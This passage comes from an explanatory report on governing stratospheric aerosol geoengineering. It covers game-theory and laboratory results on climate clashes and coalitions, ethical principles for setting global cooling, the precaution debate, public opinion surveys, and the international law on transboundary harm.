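| Moratorium | 0 °C | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Joint deployment | 0.49 °C | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

In the second row, which Heyen and colleagues call a climate clash, E produces 4.7 °C of cooling and A 4.3 °C of warming. Both spend heavily and end up with roughly the temperature they could have agreed on. These amounts are unrealistic because the model has no side effects to discourage either side, but the prospect of a clash could still change E's mind. When A cannot warm the planet, E loses only 0.10 by acting alone and has no reason to sign a treaty. Once A can retaliate, E loses 2.77, and either treaty looks better.

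The threat does not guarantee a good agreement. E would prefer joint deployment and A would prefer a moratorium. A moratorium would leave the two countries slightly worse off in total than E acting alone. The result depends on how much the countries' preferences differ. D and E, which want 0.6 and 1.0 °C, would both lose more from a moratorium than from a clash, so only joint deployment could satisfy them.

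Lehmann also accounts for the risk of intervening, and finds that agreements are less stable when countries think solar geoengineering is more dangerous. Such countries intervene less when an agreement collapses, so they have less to fear from breaking it. In his example of two opposed blocs, the formulas imply that both would keep to an agreement if they weighted losses in the next period at least 20 per cent as heavily as losses now. If they thought intervention four times as risky, the minimum would be about 29 per cent.

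### What happened when people played the game

Anna Lou Abatayo, Tavoni and three colleagues tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment with 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played in teams of two, partly because earlier research suggests that teams decide more rationally than individuals. Teammates could discuss each choice for a minute or two and had to agree on it. Each team had a fixed ideal level of total cooling of 2, 6 or 10 units.

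In each round, a team started with 150 points and earned:

150 − 4 × (size of its own effort) − 10 × (gap between total cooling and its ideal level)

A team that still wanted more cooling therefore gave up 4 points and saved 10 for each unit it added. The teams played 10 rounds in pairs and then 15 rounds in groups of six, with two teams for each ideal level. In the groups of six, each team could cool by up to 15 units, and in half of these groups it could also warm by up to 15. The best total for a group of six was 6 units of cooling, which would give the teams combined earnings of 716 points. The experimenters call these combined earnings the surplus.

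| | Nobody acts (calculated) | Cooling only | Cooling and warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted total cooling | – | 10 | 6 |
| Actual average cooling | 0 | 9.8 | 5.97 |
| Predicted share of the best surplus | – | 87% | 67% |
| Actual share of the best surplus | 75% | 82% | 34% |
| Average points, ideal level 2 | 130 | 70 | 33 |
| Average points, ideal level 6 | 90 | 109 | 67 |
| Average points, ideal level 10 | 50 | 115 | 23 |

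When teams could only cool, the two that wanted 10 units did 86 per cent of the cooling and pushed the total close to their own ideal, almost exactly as the theory of free driving predicted. The group as a whole still did better than it would have with no cooling, but the teams that wanted 2 units lost heavily.

Counter-measures brought average cooling down to the best level, but they made every kind of team poorer. Even the teams that wanted least cooling, which had most reason to welcome the ability to warm, earned less than half as much with it as without it. Teams lost 22 per cent of the best possible surplus to the cost of cooling and warming against each other, which was less than the theory predicted, and another 44 per cent to instability. Total cooling was exactly 6 units in only 4.4 per cent of cases, zero or less in about 23 per cent, and 15 or more in about 16 per cent.

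The experimenters think that many teams held back from extreme efforts to avoid escalation. This made their behaviour harder to predict, and every team had to keep adjusting to the others' guesses. When two teams played, overshooting and undershooting cost about 8 per cent of the surplus. Players in the larger groups improved with practice, but the swings never disappeared.

There are several reasons not to read these percentages as a forecast. The main part had only 12 groups of six, with six groups in each version. Teams couldn't talk to one another, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. The game had no sanctions, no force and no side effects, and warming cost the same as cooling. Each round started afresh, whereas real aerosols last a year or more and the ocean responds slowly, so real temperatures could not swing as much as the game's totals did.

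The finding that free driving beat doing nothing depends on the payoff rule, which treats too much and too little cooling as equally bad. If the rule deducted 15 points for each unit too much and 5 for each unit too little, in line with Weitzman's suggested λ, a group that produced 10 units would earn 500 points, compared with 720 if nobody acted. The experimenters expect side effects to make counter-geoengineering less attractive, and say that the threat of military action might limit free driving.

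### Small groups and whom they let in

A country that expected sanctions could look for partners. Parson (2013) considers arrangements in which some states coordinate and others stand aside, because more than two decades of climate diplomacy had failed to bring all states together. A group would be harder to punish than a single state, but Parker and colleagues doubt that outsiders would consider it any more legitimate.

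Countries that form a coalition to cool the planet might prefer to keep it small. Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira (2013) combined climate model results with a game in which a sufficiently powerful coalition sets the world's temperature. They found that members do best in the smallest coalition still strong enough to act, and that they have a reason to exclude countries that would vote for a different temperature.

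The five-country example shows why. Suppose a coalition chooses whatever cooling minimises its members' total loss, with λ = 3/4. If D and E are strong enough together, they choose 0.6 °C. Admitting C would lower this to 0.4 °C, and admitting all five would lower it to 0.2 °C. Each expansion raises the losses of both D and E, so they would rather keep the others out. With emission cuts, by contrast, countries usually try to persuade others to join. But the model assumes that only the coalition can change the temperature, so it leaves out rival programmes.

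Andreoni and colleagues tested many coalitions with a model of 155 national economies. Each coalition had at most four members, all from among the 20 largest countries by population or economic output. At least one member had to be the United States, China, India or Brazil, which they assume are the only countries able to develop SAI independently. They ran 1,833 scenarios using a representative sample of the 438,204 coalitions these rules allow. When the operators could choose where to inject, coalitions whose people lived on average between the equator and 15° North did best, keeping the world's economic losses in 2100 no higher than in a world with 1.5 °C of warming and no SAI. Coalitions with more than one of these four countries also tended to benefit the world, except those that paired the United States with China.

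Andreoni and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and have not yet reported whether the coalitions would hold together. A coalition centred near the equator would probably rely on India, Brazil or their neighbours, but Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China could withstand determined opposition. The coalitions that would serve the world best may therefore need permission from a superpower that isn't a member.

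Economists have also asked whether countries could use the threat of SAI to hold an emissions agreement together. *Challenges and Opportunities of Solar Geoengineering for Climate Governance* (Furini and Finus, 2026) studies how SAI and emissions policy interact. In one type of model, identical countries agree to cut emissions so far that SAI is no longer worth using. If one leaves, the rest abandon the extra cuts. SAI then becomes attractive again, and some country deploys it, harming all the others.

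In an illustrative example, five countries each gain 12 units from the agreement. This threat to deploy aerosols if a country leaves then works only if deployment would harm every other country by between about 5.7 and 10.5 units. If the harm is smaller, a country gains by leaving even after the punishment. If it is greater, the threat deters nobody, because the remaining four would also suffer from deployment and would rather make up the missing cuts themselves. Threatening a military attack on an established programme has the same weakness, since the attackers would suffer too.

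### Great powers and weak states

None of these responses would reliably stop the United States or China. Sanctions against either would badly hurt the countries imposing them, an attack would risk war between major powers, and counter-geoengineering does not exist. The other superpower might resist, but Horton and colleagues think nobody can predict who would prevail. The main restraint on a great power would be its own judgement that the cooling wasn't worth the damage to its trade and alliances. That is a good reason to expect it to seek partners, though not necessarily the consent of most countries. Horton also co-wrote Parker's and Heyen's papers, so the argument that other countries' responses would restrain a deployer has fewer independent sources than the number of papers suggests.

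Weaker states face much stronger restraints. The governments that supplied their aircraft or bases could refuse to help. Sanctions would hurt them more, and a powerful opponent could attack their airfields at less risk. A weak state that ignored protests could probably keep a large programme going only if the great powers disagreed about stopping it.

Schenuit and co-authors examine a scenario set in 2040 in which states vulnerable to climate change deploy solar geoengineering, and a bloc made up of Security Council members, Japan and Germany has to decide how to respond. The bloc's response depends heavily on what the scenario assumes about international relations. If the great powers were divided, one of them might protect the vulnerable states, or even supply the aircraft and let those states take the blame.

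## Whose tolerance for risk should count?

A country might prevail in a dispute over the world's temperature without having any right to set it for everyone else. Science can't show how much cooling is best, which makes it harder to say who does have that right. Forecasts only describe what might happen, and governments also have to decide which possible harms they most want to avoid.

### Why the same forecast can justify different choices

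Suppose scientists tell two governments that the best amount of cooling for their countries is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 1.0 °C. These are the amounts that countries A to E want in the five-country example, but here they are possible answers for each country. Each government must choose how much to cool before anyone knows which answer is right. One governs farmers who depend on the monsoon, so it fears the side effects of cooling and sets λ, the weight on too much cooling, at 3/4. The other governs cities with dangerously hot summers and sets λ at 1/4. The table shows the average loss each would expect under Weitzman's rule.

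| Cooling chosen | Government that fears drought (λ = 3/4) | Government that fears heat (λ = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 °C | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 °C | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 °C | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 °C | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Under Weitzman's rule, a government should keep adding cooling until the chance that it already has enough reaches 1 − λ. That threshold is 25 per cent for the government that fears drought, which does best with 0.2 °C of cooling, and 75 per cent for the one that fears heat, which does best with 0.6 °C. Neither has misread the science. Research that narrowed the uncertainty would bring their choices closer together, but the rainfall effects that worry the farmers are among the hardest to predict.

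Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate whether SAI is worthwhile for the world as a whole. Meier and Traeger (2026), in *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences*, note that models without uncertainty tend to show major benefits, but that the results depend heavily on the side effects assumed. Their 2023 version illustrates this with a planner who can start SAI in 2050, when the world is 1.8 °C warmer than before industrialisation. They assume that 3 °C of warming would cost 3.2 per cent of world output, and that each million tonnes of sulphur injected per year would cost 0.1 per cent in side effects and operations. The planner would then inject about 5 million tonnes of sulphur a year (10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide) and expect a net gain of 0.19 per cent of world output.

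At that dose, the programme is assumed to cost about 0.5 per cent of output. If the cost were 40 per cent higher, the gain would vanish. Meier and Traeger collect other economists' estimates, which range from zero to about twice their own figure, and acknowledge that these estimates have hardly any empirical basis. The assumed harm from warming matters just as much. When they doubled it, the best dose also doubled and the expected gain rose to 0.48 per cent.

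The planner also needs an attitude to risk, which Meier and Traeger take from research on how investors price shares. A person with that attitude would give up nearly 4 per cent of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 per cent. This attitude is fairly cautious, but there is no particular reason why a herder in Niger should share it.

Even with this caution, uncertainty lowers the starting dose only slightly. After ten years the planner knows more about the side effects and the cooling, and has a 25 per cent chance of stopping the programme (just under 10 per cent if warming does more damage). Being able to adjust or stop raises the expected gain from 0.19 to 0.28 per cent of output.

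This result relies on two generous assumptions. One is that a decade of use would reveal much of the harm, although separating a programme's effect on rainfall from natural variability might take longer. The other is that a termination shock would do no extra harm, because damage in the model depends on the temperature and not on how fast it rises. By the Royal Society's rates, 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would mask roughly 0.6 to 1.25 °C of warming, well above the 0.4 °C at which a sudden stop becomes dangerous, so a planner who decided to give up would probably have to wind the programme down slowly.

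### Five principles and the cooling they would allow

The model has a single planner, so it doesn't specify whose losses and fears the planner should consider. The table applies five possible principles to the five-country example, with λ = 3/4 for every country.

| Principle | Cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's gains and losses | 0.2 °C | 0.50 |
| Give priority to the worst off | 1.0 °C if that is E, 0 °C if it is A | 2.10 or 0.55 |
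| Require everyone's consent | 0 °C, or 0.2 °C if the others compensate A | 0.55 or 0.50 |
| Leave it to each state | 1.0 °C if every state may act, 0 °C if no state may change another's climate | 2.10 or 0.55 |
| Protect future people | Up to about 0.4 °C, if they must be able to stop safely | At most 0.65 |

### Adding up gains and losses

People who would add up everyone's gains and losses assume that each person counts equally and that a large enough gain to some can outweigh a loss to others. With 0.2 °C of cooling, country A loses 0.15 and the other four countries gain 0.20 between them, so the total rises by 0.05. The strongest real-world argument for this approach is the number of lives at stake. If Harding and colleagues' central estimate is right, 1 °C of cooling would prevent more than 400,000 deaths a year, and a government that refused it to spare a smaller number of people from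 harm would need a strong justification.

However, in their 2021 article *Clash of Geofutures and the Remaking of Planetary Order*, McLaren and Corry object that economic models assume winners could compensate losers, although societies value the same impacts differently. Climate models likewise tend to assume a single planner working for global welfare. No existing institution would make the winners pay, and their ability to pay does not help a farmer whose crop fails.

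Adding up countries' losses also requires a common scale. If the scale is money, a small percentage loss in a rich country can outweigh a ruinous one in a poor country. And nobody can calculate the total without choosing a risk weight, λ. Lowering λ from 3/4 to 1/4 raises the amount of cooling that minimizes total loss from 0.2 to 0.6 °C. The calculation could use each country's own λ, but governments would then have a reason to exaggerate their fears.

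### Priority for the worst off

Catriona McKinnon (2026), who chairs a working group on solar geoengineering at the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, writes that most ethical approaches focus on how a choice affects the most vulnerable. Most of the world's people did little to cause climate change, and many already suffer from it. On this view, a gain matters more when it goes to someone who has less. Evidence on heat gives this view some support, since cooling would prevent deaths mainly in hot, poor regions and cause deaths mainly in cold, rich ones.

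Giving some people priority can conflict sharply with minimizing total deaths. On Harding and colleagues' central estimates, a degree of cooling would raise Boston's death rate by 3.5 times as much as it lowered Delhi's. If the two cities had equal populations, the cooling would increase total deaths. Someone who gave priority to Delhi would have to count each life there as worth at least 3.5 lives in Boston to accept it. Many people would accept such a weighting for money, but far fewer would for deaths.

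A more serious problem is that the same programme could affect the worst off in different ways. It could spare a labourer in India from lethal heat while drying the monsoon that waters a neighbour's fields, and could leave Malawians with less protein in their maize. Some of the world's poorest people would therefore gain while others lost, and who had lost would depend partly on the baseline used for comparison. McKinnon leaves open whether the technology would protect vulnerable people or entrench their vulnerability.

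### Requiring consent

Most people think a surgeon must respect a patient's refusal of an operation, even one that would probably help. Those who demand consent for SAI apply a similar rule to whole peoples. The clearest statement of this view is *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026), by a group of scholars led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam. They argue that participation in decisions about SAI is not consent, because non-binding consultation leaves the decision with the few states able to deploy it. They appeal to the principle of free, prior and informed consent in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

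Refusing consent can stop a local project. *Who opposes solar geoengineering* (2026) credits the Saami Council with a central part in the cancellation of Harvard's SCoPEx trial. But a global programme would affect everyone, and the Amsterdam group itself says that consenting to a single project differs from jointly governing a planetary one.

Requiring every country's consent would not have to mean a complete ban. In the five-country example, A would refuse 0.2 °C of cooling without compensation, but the others together gain 0.20 and could compensate A for the 0.15 it loses, which would give all five a reason to agree. But A could hold out for nearly the whole 0.20, and with 193 states the chance that nobody refuses is tiny.

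Another objection is that nobody in Niger agreed to be warmed by other countries' emissions. Requiring consent only for new interventions protects the present course, which means more heat for a hot country. Wewerinke-Singh replies that the harm already done is a reason to stop emitting, and that SAI would answer "one experiment on the climate system with a second".

### Leaving it to each state

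A government answers to its own people, and no world authority has power over it. A government may also know better than outsiders which risks its citizens would accept. A state facing lethal heat could claim a duty to protect its citizens, and most governments in that position would probably make the same claim.

Letting each state decide for itself works well for risks that stay within its borders, such as those from its own dams. The effects of SAI cross borders, so one state's decision overrides everyone else's. Sovereignty can therefore support opposite conclusions, that E is free to cool the planet or that A is entitled not to have its climate changed. African environment ministers have used it in the second way. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, in *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, describes their call for non-use as grounded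 in environmental justice, sovereignty and the protection of future generations. A state that relied on this argument would also have a strong complaint against large emitters, which have been changing its climate for more than a century.

In 2019 McLaren and Corry interviewed eight government negotiators, 15 people from civil society and six climate modellers, during and in the months after talks on a failed UN Environment Assembly resolution. Many modellers and some delegates saw the technology as a tool for reducing climate risk, separate from politics. Others saw it as something that powerful states would impose, and some as a new form of colonialism. The sample is small, and the interviews are evidence of how people disagree, not of how likely such an imposition is. They do suggest that many people would not accept an appeal to the deploying state's sovereignty.

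### Protecting people who would inherit the programme

Even a modest programme might last for decades or centuries, so most of the people who would live with it have not been born and can't consent, vote or bargain. Economists often count their welfare at a discount. Meier and Traeger's model reduces the weight on future welfare by about 1.4 per cent a year, so a loss a century from now counts for about a quarter of the same loss today. Anyone who thinks a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant would reject this discounting.

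McKinnon asks whether solar geoengineering would give future people more time or lock them into a continuously engineered world. One way to limit the risk of lock-in would be to allow only as much cooling as a later generation could safely stop. The Royal Society's threshold of about 0.4 °C is a rough guide to that amount. Reducing peak warming by 0.3 °C would fall within it, but offsetting a full degree would not.

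Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, suggest that rapid cooling might help to avoid tipping points that emission cuts would be too slow to prevent, including some involving glaciers. Later generations could decide to end a programme, but they could not restore lost ice or extinct species. Whether or not present governments use aerosols, they would close off some options for later generations.

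### Does precaution mean never using it?

Governments often appeal to precaution when deciding how to handle serious and uncertain harm. In May 2026 UNEP published a working paper that found solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change but recommended more research under global oversight. Its statement that "precaution does not mean paralysis" provoked the Amsterdam group's response.

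The group developed its argument in a November 2026 journal article, which the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises. Precaution normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. The group argues that nobody could safely obtain that evidence for solar geoengineering, since any programme large enough to provide it would impose the risks it was meant to measure. It concludes that states should not develop the technology, test it outdoors or deploy it, but that research on the atmosphere and climate should remain free. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist and a co-author of the article, says that only full-scale deployment could show what the technology would do to ecosystems.

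They also put the burden of proof on those who want to develop the technology, and reject any attempt to justify it by comparing its risks with those of warming. In their view, the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions. (States' legal duty of due diligence raises separate questions.)

Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, reach a different conclusion from European Union law. Governments usually apply precaution where the present situation is safe and a new product might not be. Using stratospheric aerosols and not using them both carry risks, and Davies and Vinders see "no clearly precautionary path". Precaution would still oblige decision-makers to survey the evidence on the risks of every option, but the choice of which risks to accept is then political.

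On these grounds they criticise the European Group on Ethics (EGE), which advises the European Commission. The group's *Opinion on Solar Radiation Modification* (2024) recommended a temporary moratorium on large experiments. Davies and Vinders find the recommendation unremarkable, but object that the EGE considered the risks of the technology but not the risk that it might come too late to prevent a catastrophe. They make the same complaint about SAPEA's evidence review. Wieners, Hofbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Solar Radiation Modification is risky, but so is rejecting it*, also want governments to weigh both sets of risks, and think scientists don't yet understand either well enough.

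The two camps compare solar geoengineering with different futures. The Amsterdam group compares it with deep cuts in emissions, which would be safer. Davies and Vinders reply that the safer outcome may not be likely, and that the danger lies in failing to achieve the cuts. A small country that has already cut its emissions can't ensure that every other country does the same.

But the prospect of cooling might itself make emission cuts less likely. Meier and Traeger estimate the best carbon price, a measure of how much effort it is worth making to avoid each tonne of carbon dioxide, for a rational planner who knows that an SAI programme might fail. The expectation of SAI lowers that price from $53 to $40 a tonne, or from $100 to $61 if they assume greater damage from warming. If the programme did fail, the world would have cut its emissions too little in the meantime. Real governments don't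 behave like this planner, though, and most already charge far less than $40 a tonne. Wiener and colleagues report mixed evidence on people's behaviour, with many studies finding that solar geoengineering has no effect on support for emission cuts, or even increases it.

Davies and Vinders compare the worry that SAI would discourage emissions cuts with opposing a new lung cancer treatment because it might discourage smokers from quitting. That objection wouldn't be ridiculous, but medical regulators rarely make it, and they run anti-smoking campaigns alongside the research. The comparison is imperfect because a smoker who relies on the treatment mainly endangers himself, while countries that relied on SAI would add carbon dioxide to everyone's air.

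The disagreement about testing is smaller than it appears. Like the Amsterdam group, Meier and Traeger think scientists are unlikely to greatly reduce the uncertainty before trying the technology on a large scale. They conclude that a forward-looking planner should try it and be ready to stop, whereas the Amsterdam group concludes that nobody should try it. The group's premise is strongest for effects on regional rainfall and ecosystems, and weaker for questions such as how the particles grow, which small releases could help to answer. Davies and Vinders note that researchers can start with experiments too small to have significant wider effects and scale up slowly.

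The burden of proof also works as a risk weight, since requiring proof of safety before any use amounts to setting λ close to 1. In the example of the two governments, any λ above 0.8 would lead to no cooling, however much a country feared heat. The rule therefore favours people who would suffer from side effects over people who would suffer from heat. There may be good reasons for that, including that a deployer would be responsible for the side effects. But it is still a judgement about whose risks matter more, and calling it precaution doesn't justify it.

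Davies and Vinders add that EU precautionary measures must be provisional, and that a permanent decision for or against the technology would therefore be irrational and unlawful. The Amsterdam group could accept regular reviews, but probably not an agreement that governments expected to lapse as soon as warming got worse.

### Is solar geoengineering compatible with democracy?

A government might accept any of these principles and still have no fair way to apply it. In *Why Solar Radiation Management Geoengineering and Democracy Won't Mix*, Szerszynski, Kearnes and colleagues (2013) argued that the technology itself was the problem. Its uneven and uncertain effects would cause conflict within existing institutions, and it would need autocratic control because it acts on the whole planet. They also expected states' motives for using it to be mixed and unstable, and economic interests to come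 to shape it.

Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018) replied in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* that technologies have no built-in politics and that democratic institutions are resilient enough to manage solar geoengineering. They also argued that democracy doesn't include a basic right to opt out of collective decisions, and that the technology might not require excessive rule by experts or concentrate power. They did not claim that governments would use it democratically, or even that this was likely.

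The point about opting out is persuasive within one country. Citizens can't opt out of their government's defence policy either, but they can vote the government out. A voter in Mali has no such power over a programme run from Washington or Beijing. For people outside the deploying state, the point is persuasive only if they have some share in the decision, and it is far from clear what share each country should have.

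Voters in the deploying country could also lose some control over the policy. If a programme were masking a full degree of warming, a party elected to end it could not safely do so within one term. Voters would have more room to change the policy if the programme were smaller.

Biermann and colleagues argue in *Solar Geoengineering* (2022) that the present international political system cannot govern the technology at planetary scale in an inclusive and just way. This claim is narrower than the claim that the technology is undemocratic by nature, and harder to rebut. Horton's own later work gives it some support, since he and his co-authors conclude that only two governments could sustain a large programme against determined opposition. A moderate programme that many states had agreed on would raise fewer problems, but no institution yet exists to run one.

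### What people in richer and poorer countries say

Both sides in these disputes often claim to speak for poorer countries, but until recently researchers had asked few people there what they thought. For *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies* (2024), Baum, Fritz and colleagues surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries and 19 languages, with samples matched to each country's population by age, sex and region. *Global Surveys Challenge Assumptions on Public Opinion of SRM* (2025), by Baum and two co-authors, breaks down the answers on deploying stratospheric aerosol injection by national income.

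| Country group | Fully reject | Somewhat reject | Neither | Somewhat support | Fully support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-income | 8% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 32% |
| High-income | 15% | 18% | 27% | 27% | 13% |

Support was 62 per cent in middle-income countries and 40 per cent in high-income ones, where supporters still outnumbered opponents. But people everywhere preferred planting trees and other ways of removing carbon dioxide. *Demographics shape public preferences*, another analysis of the 30-country data, gives SAI an average of 3.33 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.43 for forests.

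People in poorer countries were no less worried overall, but they worried about different things. Baum and colleagues found more concern in the Global South that solar geoengineering would spread risks unequally between rich and poor countries and weaken the motivation to cut emissions. People in the Global North worried more about unintended side effects and threats to humans and nature. Respondents in the South were also younger (37 on average, compared with 45), and 53 per cent of them had experienced a major natural disaster in the previous three years, compared with 33 per cent in the North. Once the researchers accounted for the average age of each country's population, being in the North or the South no longer made a significant difference. The study covered only 30 countries, so the effect of average age could be due to other things that younger countries have in common.

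None of the 30 countries surveyed is low-income by the World Bank's definition. The survey included Kenya, Nigeria and India, but not Niger, Mali or Chad, whose people would face the greatest risk from a badly designed programme and might benefit greatly from a good one.

Contzen, Perlaviciute and colleagues found more caution in *Public opinion about solar radiation management* (2024). They told 2,248 members of the public and 4,583 students in 20 countries about the main arguments on each side before asking for their views. On average, participants expected mostly negative consequences and thought the technology would do little to limit warming, but might tolerate it as a last resort, which the researchers call "conditional, reluctant acceptance". Acceptance was again higher in the Global South than in much of the North, but countries within each group varied so much that the researchers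 advise against treating either as a bloc.

Surveys in five European countries found that as many as two-thirds of people had never heard of the technology (Centre for Future Generations, 2026, *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification*). Most accepted research under certain conditions, and preferred independent review and agreed rules to a moratorium. They were more wary of outdoor experiments, which many thought should wait for international agreement.

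Public opinion sometimes differs from government policy. Mexico's government announced a ban on experiments after Make Sunsets released balloons there. In a later survey described by Baum and his co-authors, Mexicans supported developing and deploying the technology more than people in Britain or the United States did, and showed little interest in an international ban. Across all 30 countries surveyed, only about a third of people chose an international ban from a list of policies. However, they were choosing policies they would consider necessary before anyone used the technology, so the question may not have suited people who opposed any use.

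The surveys don't show that the African and Mexican governments misrepresent their citizens. Between 75 and 80 per cent of those surveyed said they knew little or nothing about solar geoengineering, and Baum and colleagues warn that some answers may be "pseudo-opinions", which could change quickly once people learn more. Ministers may have thought about it for longer, and may also be using the issue to press richer countries to cut emissions. The surveys would carry more weight under a principle requiring the consent of peoples than under one requiring the consent of governments, but answers on a five-point scale couldn't count as consent to a programme lasting generations under either principle.

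Discussions show more fully what people want than questionnaires do. For *Public perceptions on solar geoengineering from focus groups in 22 countries*, Low and colleagues (2024) held one urban and one rural group in each country, with 323 participants in all. Groups in the Global South were more hopeful about the technology but also raised a wider range of concerns, including unfairness in climate policy so far and the risk of conflict between states. In both North and South, participants strongly preferred countries to coordinate and to involve the public from the research stage onwards, but doubted that governments would manage either.

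## What does international law already require?

There is no treaty on stratospheric aerosol injection. The rules that might apply come from agreements on aviation, wildlife, weapons, the sea, the ozone layer and greenhouse gases, and from custom, meaning practices that states accept as law even without a treaty. Lawyers disagree about how far these rules apply.

Suppose a state releases sulphur dioxide from tanker aircraft based on its own soil. Some stay above its territory and others fly over the high seas. None enters another country's airspace, and the government has not asked for anyone's agreement.

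| Body of law | Whom it binds | What it demands of this state | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law and the law of the sea | Nearly every state | Stay out of others' airspace without permission | The state whose airspace the aircraft enter |
| Custom on cross-border harm | Every state | Take care to prevent harm, assess the risk, notify and consult | Courts whose authority the state has accepted |
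| Biodiversity convention and its 2010 decision | 196 parties, but not the United States | No geoengineering that may affect biodiversity (guidance only) | Nobody |
| 1977 treaty on environmental modification | 78 parties, including the United States, China and Russia | No hostile use | UN Security Council |
| 2013 amendment on marine geoengineering | Nobody yet | Nothing, even once in force, unless it puts material into the sea | National permit authorities |
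| Ozone treaties | Every UN member | Protect the ozone layer; phase out listed chemicals, which do not include sulphur dioxide | The parties, partly through trade restrictions |
| Climate treaties | Nearly every state | Cut emissions and cooperate | A committee that cannot impose penalties |

### Flying at home and over the high seas

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its land and its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Beyond that, aircraft of every country may fly freely. Civil aircraft must follow international traffic rules there, but military aircraft need only show due regard for the safety of civil ones. An air force that released sulphur dioxide 20 km above the middle of the Pacific would probably not break aviation law.

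The haze would then drift through other countries' airspace. Australia made a similar complaint in 1973, when it took France to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, over radioactive fallout from French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Court told France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian soil. France denied the Court's authority over the matter and kept testing that summer and the next. It then announced an end to its atmospheric tests, and the Court closed the case without deciding whether the fallout had violated Australia's sovereignty.

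That is the nearest precedent for a lawsuit against an SAI programme, but it offers objectors only limited reassurance because France stopped when it chose to.

### The duty to prevent harm to other states

The most important rule here dates from 1941, when an arbitration tribunal ruled on sulphur dioxide fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged land in the United States. It held that no state may let its territory be a source of such injury to another. The International Court of Justice has since extended the duty to areas beyond any state's borders, so it also covers flights over the high seas.

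According to Martin and Moore, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm, but it does not have to guarantee that none occurs. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. Before it starts, the state must assess the environmental impact. If the assessment finds a risk of significant harm to other states, it must notify them, share the information and consult them in good faith about reducing the risk. A programme that skipped these steps would be unlawful even before it caused any harm. Injection into the northern hemisphere alone would clearly require them, since it caused drought in the Sahel in Haywood and colleagues' simulations. A programme balanced between the hemispheres probably would too, since models disagree about its effects on the monsoons.

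The harder case is a state that consults everyone and still faces objections. Martin and Moore argue that it would break the rule by going ahead if the assessment had revealed a risk of harm. The cases support this less than Martin and Moore suggest. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had authorised a pulp mill without first informing Argentina, as a treaty on their shared river required. But it also held that Uruguay was not obliged to delay building after the negotiation period ended. It rejected Argentina's demand to have the mill dismantled and held that the finding of a breach was a sufficient remedy. The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, took a similar position in its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm. If consultations fail, the state must take the other states' interests into account, but those states have no veto.

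A government that published an honest assessment and listened to objections for two years would have met most of its procedural duties. Whether it had also taken "all appropriate measures" would depend on the programme. The claim that it had looks hopeless for a design that dries the Sahel, but arguable for a small, balanced one.

Objectors who waited for damage would have to prove its cause. The 1941 tribunal required clear and convincing evidence even though the case involved a single smelter a few miles from the border. Martin and Moore think it would be very hard to show the ICJ that a particular programme had shifted a distant monsoon. In the earlier illustration of a balanced programme, the programme accounted for only about 15 per cent of the drought risk. The judges would also need to choose a baseline, which no court has yet done for SAI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Climate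 interventions FAQ spotlight* calls the duty mainly procedural and says it is hard to enforce because harm, or even a risk of harm, is difficult to prove.

Suing early avoids the problem of proof, but Martin and Moore find little precedent for using the duty to block an activity in advance, and the ICJ is reluctant to issue interim orders that would in effect decide the case. The court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. If a case succeeded after decades of flights, the usual order to stop would cause a termination shock.

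The International Law Commission (ILC) has come closer than most bodies to addressing stratospheric aerosol injection directly. In its 2021 atmosphere guidelines, it called for "prudence and caution" in any intentional large-scale modification of the atmosphere, and for compliance with existing law, including the rules on impact assessment. In its 2006 principles, it urged states to ensure compensation for damage from hazardous but lawful activities. Neither text is binding, but courts often treat the ILC's work as evidence of customary international law.

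### The 2010 biodiversity decision

The Convention on Biological Diversity is the only treaty with nearly universal membership whose parties have taken a position on geoengineering as a whole. In decision X/33, adopted in 2010, they said that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have properly considered the risks. They exempted small-scale research in a controlled setting. A global programme of stratospheric aerosol injection is covered by this decision, and the convention applies to activities under a party's control wherever they occur, including over the high seas.

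The relevant passage of the decision opens by inviting governments to "consider" a list of guidance, according to their national circumstances and priorities, so a party that ignored it would not automatically be in breach. Martin and Moore doubt that the decisions create obligations that could trigger the convention's procedure for settling disputes. In 2012 the parties described the precautionary approach, the no-harm rule and the duty of assessment as an incomplete basis for global regulation. Campaigners still call the decision a de facto moratorium, as HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition opposed to geoengineering, did in November 2026 when it asked governments at the UN climate conference to uphold it.

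The parties have since strengthened their language. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024) reaffirmed the 2010 paragraph and, referring to that and related decisions, urged parties "to ensure their implementation". It also invited governments to report what they had done in response. The Pacific small island states proposed the reaffirmation, according to Third World Network, a campaign group based in Malaysia. ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) says the decision went further than the original.

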